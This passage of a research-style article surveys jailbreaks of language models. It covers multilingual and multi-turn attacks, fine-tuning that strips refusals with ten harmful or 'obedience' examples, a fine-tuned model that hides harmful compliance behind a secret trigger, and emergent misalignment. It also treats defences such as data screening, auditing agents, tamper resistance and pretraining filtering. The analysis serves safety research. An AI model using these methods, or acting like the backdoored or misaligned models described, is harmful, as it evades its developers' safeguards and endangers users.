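| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 25.8% |

Qwen-27B refused about as reliably in Amharic as in Chinese, while Olmo-32B complied with a quarter of the requests in Bengali and Albanian. The amount of text in a language predicts these results poorly. On Olmo-32B, attacks succeeded less often in Amharic than in Arabic, which has far more text online. Either the model refuses more reliably in Amharic or it understands less, and the success rate alone can't show which.

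### Conversations over several turns

Marx and Dunaiski had much more success with multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker spreads the forbidden request over several messages that each seem fairly harmless. Someone might ask the film model where the last scene takes place, then who appears in it, and then what those characters have just learned. Together, the answers reveal the ending, though the user never asked for it directly.

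The researchers selected 55 English conversations that Google Translate handled well from a collection of successful jailbreaks by human testers. A program then sent the user's messages to each model in order, regardless of the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 53% to 84% in English, 60% to 78% in Afrikaans, 42% to 71% in Swahili, and 22% to 58% in Xhosa and Zulu. Translation usually made this attack less effective, so the jailbreak worked because of the conversation rather than the language.

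In a second experiment, native speakers corrected the opening message, sent it to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Grok, and continued for up to ten messages, adapting what they wrote to the model's replies.

| Language | Automated conversations | Native speakers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
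| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |
| Overall, as reported | 59.8% | 75.8% | +16.0 |

The overall figures include English. The simple average of the five rates for native speakers is 72.1%, so the reported 75.8% is presumably weighted toward languages with more conversations, such as Afrikaans.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether a low-resource jailbreak succeeds, citing correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between the quality of a language's machine translations and its success rate. Better translation surely helps when a message has become unintelligible, and Xhosa and Zulu did produce more gibberish and irrelevant answers than the other languages. But the languages that Google translates well are probably also those that the models understand best, and with only four translated languages, the experiment can't separate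 the two explanations.

A more serious problem is that English needed no translation, yet its success rate rose by 15 points when people took over from the program, more than in Zulu or Xhosa. Unlike the program, the people could react to the model, and they tested three models instead of seven. Either change could account for the whole increase in Zulu and Xhosa. Only Afrikaans gained more than English, by about five points. To isolate the effect of translation, the researchers would have had to send corrected and uncorrected versions of the same fixed conversations to the same models, much as Deng and colleagues did for single requests.

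Testers' skill also varied widely, with one Zulu speaker succeeding 29% of the time and another 79%. Swahili had only one speaker. The testers themselves decided when a conversation had become harmful. The 16-point increase therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of better translation. These limitations don't weaken the finding that the models could be led into harmful answers through conversation, including in languages with very little text online.

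Counting the web pages in a language gives only a rough idea of how well a model handles it. Afrikaans, for example, has about the same share of Common Crawl as Swahili, 0.0095%, but its results were much closer to those for English. Its similarity to Dutch may have helped both the translation software and the models.

### Mixed-language prompts

An attacker can also use several languages in one prompt. Marx and Dunaiski describe one method that translates individual words of a request into randomly chosen languages, and another that places a harmful question among harmless ones in different languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports success rates for word mixing of 67% on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4, both now obsolete models.

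Developers can treat Base64 as suspicious more easily than mixed language. Lemofouet and colleagues note that people in many African communities routinely switch languages within a conversation. A filter that blocked mixed prompts would block a lot of ordinary speech, so safeguards have to be based on the meaning of the message.

### Translating the safety training

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse in more languages. Deng and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. They had the model expand a few English examples into 50 pairs of requests and responses, 30% of them about unsafe requests and the rest ordinary, and then translate the pairs into nine other languages. They fine-tuned the model on all 500 pairs through OpenAI's service. The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 10% to 4% for plain requests, and from 81% to 60% for requests that used the AIM jailbreak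 prompt.

More safety data made the model safer but less useful. As the researchers raised the share of unsafe requests in the training data from zero to 100%, accuracy on two sets of ordinary questions fell from 47% to 35%. They thought the drop might have happened because the refusals were too brief and uniform. The translations can also be a problem, since the model has to write training examples in languages it may know badly.

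Training in some languages doesn't guarantee safety in others. SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe responses to 4% of the MultiJail requests in Thai but 30% in Swahili. There are thousands of languages, and good training examples are most expensive in the languages that have the fewest of them. Later methods therefore try to extend the refusals a model has already learned in English to other languages.

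### Self-distillation from English

Distillation normally trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, but the teacher gets extra information. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use this to transfer refusals from English. For a harmful request in Bengali, the procedure is as follows:

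1. The student receives only the Bengali request.
2. The teacher receives the same request, its English original, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. The English text should trigger the refusals that the model already has.
3. One of the two writes a response. In the "on-policy" version this is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
4. At each token of that response, the method compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to every possible next token.
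5. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed.

If x is the Bengali request, x* the English one, C the instruction and y the response, the student minimizes the average over all tokens t of

wₜ · KL( p_S(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | x, x*, C, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and KL measures how much they differ. The method needs only translated requests, so nobody has to write or buy model answers in Bengali.

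The weight wₜ concentrates training on the tokens that decide whether the response is a refusal. It is the product of two numbers, one for how sure the teacher is about the next token and one for how unlikely the student finds the teacher's favourite. Suppose the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.1. The weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If the student already gives that token a probability of 0.95, the weight is only 0.045, so training largely ignores it. (The method then rescales the weights within each response.)

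Qin and colleagues trained four small open models with requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. On LLaMA-3-8B, the on-policy version of their training cut the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21% to 2%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, the rate fell from 70% to 4%, compared with 51% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same four languages. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48% with on-policy training but fell to 18% with supervised fine-tuning.

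In other versions of the experiment, giving the teacher only the English request as extra information lowered LLaMA-3-8B's average attack success rate to 7%, and giving it only the instruction lowered the rate to 8%. Giving it a finished refusal to copy lowered the rate only to 12% and reduced accuracy on the knowledge test to 19%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the model then learned a shortcut instead of the reasoning behind a refusal. Leaving out the weights raised the success rate only from 2% to 3%, so most of the reduction came from the English context.

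The reported results for Qwen-3-8B are much worse, but they count invalid responses as successful attacks, which the 2023 studies did not. The attack success rate in Swahili was 95% before training and 64% after the off-policy version. Of that 64%, 57 points were invalid responses and fewer than 7 were unsafe. The model had mostly stopped giving harmful answers but could not write a sensible refusal in Swahili, so it was safer than the 64% rate suggests but of little use to Swahili speakers.

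The method can only transfer existing refusals, so it needs a model that already refuses well in English, and the model must also follow instructions in its prompt. Qin and colleagues warn that poorly translated training requests can harm the result. Their safety tests used only single requests, so they don't show whether the trained models would resist the conversations that worked for Marx and Dunaiski.

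### Other ways to carry refusals across languages

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases safety training on a part of the model where the language of a request matters less. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the early and late layers, the model's representations of requests group mainly by language, but around the middle they group by meaning, so the same question has similar representations in English and Swahili. The method finds the layer where grouping by meaning is strongest and trains a small add-on network to predict from that layer whether a request is harmful. It then trains the main model to use this prediction when it responds.

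Using safety data only in English, Chinese and Korean, the method reduced the success rate of Swahili attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 56% to 13%. Six other training methods using the same languages left it between 44% and 57%. The add-on's accuracy in Swahili rose with the main model's general knowledge of Swahili, then levelled off. This is a hopeful variation on the argument about scale, because a model's better understanding of a language can also make the add-on more accurate. The method was less effective when the harmful meaning was only implied, as in some requests written in emoji.

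A safety classifier can handle translated requests without changes to the main model. Lemofouet and colleagues cite 2025 work that found that translating a message into English before classifying it beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The defender can therefore use the same translation software as the attacker, but will face the same translation errors. For some tasks, local data seems to work better. A classifier built for Singapore, where people often mix English with other languages, performed worse when its developers added simple machine translations to its training data.

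Translated tests have a related limitation, since they contain only harms that someone first thought of in English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in Hausa, a major West African language, in which an OpenAI open-weight model presented toxic local products as safe for people. This was a gap in the model's safeguards, not a jailbreak. A translated copy of AdvBench would be unlikely to include a question about such products.

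### Refusals in companies' own tests

Companies' published tests cover few languages. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports testing Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.7% of responses were harmless, compared with 99.5% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's own website. Both results were measured without the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs around the model. Anthropic says it graded conservatively, counting some responses as harmful because they included procedural detail, even though they discouraged the act.

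These are averages over all seven languages, so they could hide a weakness in one of them. If each language supplied the same number of requests and six had perfect scores, the seventh could score as low as 63% with an overall rate of 94.7%. The same calculation for the website gives a minimum of 97%. None of the seven is a low-resource language by the MultiJail definition.

Anthropic does test low-resource languages for another purpose, to measure how well a model can answer in them. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the company's first to compare the accuracy of a model's answers in English with that in several such languages. This ability also matters for jailbreaks, because translating a harmful request is more useful to an attacker if the model can answer it well. Governments have also started to work on evaluation methods. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*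 (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, brought together participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere to improve the testing of models across languages.

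## Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 until they stop refusing

In October 2023, Deng and colleagues reported using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests in more languages. The same month, Qi and colleagues reported using the service to make the model stop refusing, which took only ten training examples and cost less than $0.20. They did the same to Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, and found that customers could also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

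Both models are now obsolete. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rates below are therefore historical, but researchers still use these attacks to test new defences.

### The objective and the test

Fine-tuning minimizes the same sum as instruction tuning, but it starts from the weights θ of the aligned model and looks for a change Δθ:

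Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each example adds a penalty, which grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the target response aᵢ, given the system prompt sᵢ and the user's message uᵢ. The sum has no term for preserving the refusals that the model learned earlier, so they can disappear if losing them makes the new examples easier to fit. In contrast, the formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

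To measure how much fine-tuning weakened the models' safety, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4, the LLM judge, received the policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide, and scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5, so partly harmful answers don't count towards it. The researchers tested the original and fine-tuned models with the same system prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain a difference between them.

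### Ten harmful examples

The most direct attack trained the models on pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers from Anthropic's red-teaming data. None of these requests appeared in the test. Training lasted five epochs (passes through the data).

| Harmful training examples | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
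| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on ten examples, the number of its answers to test requests that received the maximum harmfulness score rose from 6 to 293. For Llama 2 (the chat version with 7 billion parameters), Qi and colleagues updated the weights after each batch of ten examples, so five passes through ten examples took only five gradient steps. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. The researchers conclude that this training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

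Ten examples can't cover all 11 categories, yet the models then answered harmful requests of many kinds, so they are very unlikely to have learned the content of those answers from the training file. A policy brief on the study from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, also concludes that the fine-tuning removed guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there. The models kept their ordinary abilities and did slightly better on some tasks, so there was little or no jailbreak tax.

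### Ten examples that teach obedience

A company could try to stop this attack by rejecting harmful training data. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote ten examples with no harmful content. The examples told the model that it was an assistant that always obeys, and showed it agreeing to harmless requests, such as one for something funny about cats. This version of the attack resembles role-play combined with prefix injection, except that the model learns the role and the agreeable opening words through training.

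| Epochs | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 68.2% |

The original models received the same role-play instructions and never gave an answer that scored 5. Their training against such prompts was evidently working, and a small amount of fine-tuning undid it. The researchers measured all of these rates with the role-play instructions, so the rates don't show how the fine-tuned models would respond to a plain request.

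### Ordinary instruction data

In the third experiment, which had no attacker, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models for one epoch on public datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. These were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
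|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The damage was much smaller than in the deliberate attacks, but uneven. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average harmfulness score was 2.47. Since 31.8% of its responses scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.3, close to the minimum, so the model mostly either complied fully or gave a nearly harmless response. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where refusals weakened most.

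Larger weight updates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so a careless customer could do more harm. Catastrophic forgetting is one possible reason that harmless data has this effect. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original model's safety training. The customized model might answer requests that the original would have refused, without the company noticing.

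### Why screening the data was not enough

A data filter normally checks each training example for harmful content. This could have worked against the openly harmful examples, but the moderation tools of 2023 missed most of them. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers. Two other tools flagged between 4% and 27%. The fine-tuning service's own filter blocked none of the examples. GPT-4, which the researchers used as their judge, gave all 100 examples the maximum score, so a much better filter was already possible.

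None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the obedience examples. Each example, such as a joke about cats, is harmless on its own, and the harm came from the combined effect of all ten on the weights. Alpaca is even harder to screen out because many legitimate customers upload similar data. Suppose a cinema fine-tunes the film model on polite answers about ticket prices, and the model then starts revealing endings. A filter would find no endings in the file, and a filter that rejected polite answers would reject most customers.

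### Adding safety examples

A company that runs the training can also add examples of refusals to the customer's file. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate without them | Harmfulness rate with them | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 91.8% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
| 10 obedience examples | 10 | 87.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
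| Alpaca | 1,000 | 31.8% | 22.1% | 5.5% |

This was a substantial but partial repair. The model still gave the most harmful kind of answer to 76 of the 330 requests (23.0%), compared with 6 before any fine-tuning. The benefit of more safety data varied. With the obedience examples, doubling the safety examples from 5 to 10 cut the rate from 40.0% to 13.0%. With the 100 harmful examples, doubling them from 50 to 100 cut it only from 26.4% to 23.0%, and with Alpaca the rate was slightly lower with 500 safety examples than with 1,000. An attacker might also upload more harmful examples to outweigh the safety ones, and someone who holds the weights can leave the safety examples out.

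Testing a model after fine-tuning can miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test, almost as low as the original model's, but 63.3% with the trigger.

### What fine-tuning services check now

Companies have since added checks before and after training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan of the customer's data that stops the job if any content exceeds a set severity. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks its deployment if too many responses are harmful. The listed categories for both checks are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. They don't include malware or fraud, the areas where fine-tuning on harmless data did the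 most damage to safety in 2023.

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts. If too many responses fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the block. The service accepts files with as few as ten examples, the number Qi and colleagues used.

Stricter checks can also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a Microsoft customer whose job failed because its data contained violent text, which the customer needed to train a classifier. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that a dataset that had passed the tests before now failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. These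 are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the checks go wrong.

Harmful training data is still harder to detect when each example looks harmless on its own. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent to look for such data. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could read and summarize the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests adapted to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

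The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, eight with attacks and five with harmless data. The attacks included the obedience examples, and all had passed the existing checks. The agent audited each model 20 times. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless audits, it caught the attack in 56.2% of the audits of attacked models. That rate fell to 23.1% when the agent could only read the data, and to 19.4% when it could only run a standard set of harmful requests.

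The 1% false-alarm rate reflects a single false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models. With a threshold strict enough to avoid it, the same set of tools caught 6.2% of attacks, although a smaller set caught 45.3%. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the agent would raise about 18 false alarms for every attack it caught if one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious. That would make it more useful for choosing which jobs a person should review than for blocking customers automatically. Egler and colleagues partly attribute the false alarms to real weaknesses caused by harmless training, which a company might want to know about.

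Using several defenses at once doesn't guarantee safety either. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-4 that defeated a combination of data screening, added safety data, tests of the finished model and output classifiers.

OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI doesn't mention safety in the notice. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. But Microsoft said it would continue to offer GPT-4o fine-tuning to existing customers.

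### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A company that publishes a model's weights can't screen the data others use to fine-tune it or block the resulting model. So before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that attackers would remove the refusals and tested what they would gain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

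They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could still do as well as before on ordinary benchmarks. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They mainly compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

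In biology, the training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The training hardly improved its hacking. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either area.

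This kind of test is more informative about an open model than its refusal rate, because anyone can change the refusal rate. However, it only estimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so another team might get better performance from the model. They also compared gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned, which probably exaggerated its relative danger.

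They worry more broadly about comparing each release with the models already available. If every new open model adds only a little risk, a company can justify each release even as the total risk becomes severe. The comparison with o3 is also dated, since OpenAI plans to retire o3 on 11 December 2026.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two methods. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) rehearses the attack while the developer still controls the model. At each iteration, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model and checks whether the copy still prefers refusals. The developer then adjusts the original weights θ to minimize

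E[L(A(θ))]

where A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack A, and L is large if that model prefers harmful answers to refusals. The average runs over many simulated attacks. A further term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were.

SEAM, the other method, is designed so that fine-tuning on harmful answers ruins the model. Training on harmful answers and training on ordinary answers each move the weights in some direction, and SEAM minimizes the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. As the similarity approaches −1, each step that makes harmful answers more likely makes good ordinary answers less likely. The attacker should end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is no longer much use.

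Both methods have drawbacks. Kuo and colleagues found that the protected models generally followed ordinary instructions less well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparisons because it needed a lot of computation and had damaged fluency and unrelated abilities in earlier tests. They add that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistant methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps. That is far more than the five steps that badly weakened Llama 2's refusals, but it still takes little computation.

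An attacker may not need to fine-tune the protected model. Kuo and colleagues used simple methods that involve no further training to raise attack success rates on models protected by TAR or SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, with up to 96 tries per request. They attribute this to the harmful knowledge that remains in the model after safety training. Their own addition to the training reduced these success rates by only 10% to 20%.

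### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If the knowledge is the problem, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. The filter worked in two stages:

1. A program looked for words from a list of specialist terms. Documents with fewer than two such terms, over 90% of the total, passed without further checks.
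2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to contain dangerous knowledge.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered text did about as well on unrelated subjects as the model trained on unfiltered text.

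The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a test that uses relatively harmless facts as a stand-in for more dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the subjects that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the safeguards that the researchers had added after pretraining for comparison.

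Filtering removes information from a model's training data, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse. A model that has never read about a film's ending can't reveal it, even if it has been fine-tuned to answer everything. If the user pastes in a plot summary, though, the model can explain the ending. O'Brien and colleagues found the same with biology, where filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant passage. Combining filtering with another safeguard helped against this, but no combination they tested withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

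O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no rare knowledge. If so, filtering would do little about many of the prohibited uses in the 2023 test.

The attack's 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect that good training data would be the greater obstacle for an attacker, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The models were also small and had no chat training, so the results may not apply to much larger ones. OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in pretraining, but the model did about as well in biology as a comparable one without that reduction. Half the text may still be enough for a large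 model to learn the subject.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that has little to do with refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, started to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers in a general test from 0% to 40.7%.

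A model that has lost its refusals still does what its user asks, so it gives harmful answers only to harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model can give a malicious answer to an innocent question. For example, the film model without its refusals reveals endings to people who ask for them. It would be emergently misaligned if someone trained it to give bad advice about cinema tickets and it then gave dangerous advice about cooking. Emergent misalignment isn't a jailbreak under the definition used here, because nobody has made a request that the model would normally refuse.

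The two effects can occur together. Egler and colleagues included a model trained on insecure code among their eight attacks after checking that it also answered harmful requests. But a test of only harmful requests, like the one from 2023, could miss a model that misbehaves mainly on ordinary questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that this misbehaviour varied widely from one test question to another.

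The apparent purpose of the training examples seems to matter. Insecure code presented as educational material did not produce the effect, which suggests that the model learns more from the examples than how to write faulty code. A common explanation is that it adopts the persona of someone who would knowingly give people bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the model represents this persona before the narrow training. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for the idea that the model's state before fine-tuning matters, because its internal activity on a question at that stage helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

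Screening training data can also fail to stop emergent misalignment from passing from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but another model trained only on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned.

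## Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca's everyday instructions weakened its refusals, even though the instructions were unrelated to refusing. One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so learning one task can damage what it learned about another. Recent research mostly points to a less drastic change in refusals, in which fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but refuse the harmful ones less often.

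### A model with two weights

Suppose the film model uses only two weights to decide whether to refuse. Weight a applies when a message asks for an ending, and weight b applies to every message. The model adds the weights that apply to get a score s, and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A cinema then fine-tunes it on answered questions about ticket prices. Each example lowers b, because a lower score makes an answer more likely.

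| | Score before (a = 3, b = −1) | Chance of refusal | Score after (a = 3, b = −4) | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about tickets | −1 | 27% | −4 | 2% |
| Request for an ending | 2 | 88% | −1 | 27% |

The training data never mentioned endings, but both kinds of request depend on b, so the model now reveals most endings. Weight a hasn't changed, so the model still detects requests for endings. If some customers had asked what time a film ends, and these questions had partly activated a, training would have lowered a as well, making the model worse at telling forbidden requests from ordinary ones.

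### Three explanations

The first explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites the refusals, as when *a* falls. The second is that helpfulness training works against them, as when *b* falls, which is a form of competing objectives. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions a related idea called "elasticity", that fine-tuned models quickly regress because pretraining data greatly outweighs alignment data.

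The third explanation is that the model can still refuse but misidentifies the task it faces. After training on thousands of instructions that it should carry out, it treats a harmful request as another of them. This is compatible with the second explanation, which describes the pressure on the model that leads to this result.

The overwriting explanation is easier to test against the other two. If fine-tuning had erased the refusals, the model should be slow to relearn them. If it had erased the model's ability to recognize harmful requests, the model's internal activations should no longer separate those requests from harmless ones.

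### Evidence that the ability remains

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the obedience attack on Llama 2 in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. Fine-tuning on ten examples cut the model's safety score on AdvBench from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the score rose to about 99%. They find it implausible that ten examples could erase the effect of more than 100,000, or that another ten could restore it once it was gone. But refusal may be easy to teach, so the second ten examples might have taught it again from scratch.

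Their second experiment rules out relearning, though it concerns facts instead of refusals. The researchers trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. After they retrained it on half of the old questions, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%, so the model must have kept the facts and only stopped using them to answer.

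Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for surviving refusals inside versions of Llama 3.1 with extra safety training. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose through the model's layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and higher. Making the reply start with an apology, the reverse of prefix injection, cut the attack success rate from 60% to 2% in one version and from 86% to 35% in another. This drop is only modest evidence that the safety training survived, because a refusal is likely to follow an apology in ordinary text too.

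Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the final layer causes the change. But these activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

In a larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activations, to make this distinction in each of eight open chat models. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions of these models fine-tuned on harmless data.

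At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. Models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation at that point, compared with 87% in the other models. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. This corresponds to the two-weight example with a intact but a lower total score.

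Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, because a probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Models can also distinguish harmful requests before any safety training, so keeping that ability doesn't prove that they kept what safety training taught them. The result is strong evidence against the idea that models forget what harm looks like. There is weaker evidence that they also retain the learned response of refusing, mainly from how quickly refusals return.

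Cao and colleagues connect their result to an earlier paper by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, which found that fine-tuning often leaves a capability in place but changes how the model uses it.

### Forgetting and translated requests

The same reasoning can explain why translated requests work as jailbreaks, because safety training is itself fine-tuning and leaves the suppressed abilities in place. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety fine-tuning tends to make a model represent safe and unsafe requests in separate clusters. If the boundary between the clusters depends on features of mostly English data, the model may represent a translated unsafe request as safe and answer it as it would have without safety training. Unlike harmless fine-tuning, translation doesn't change the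 weights that produce the refusal.

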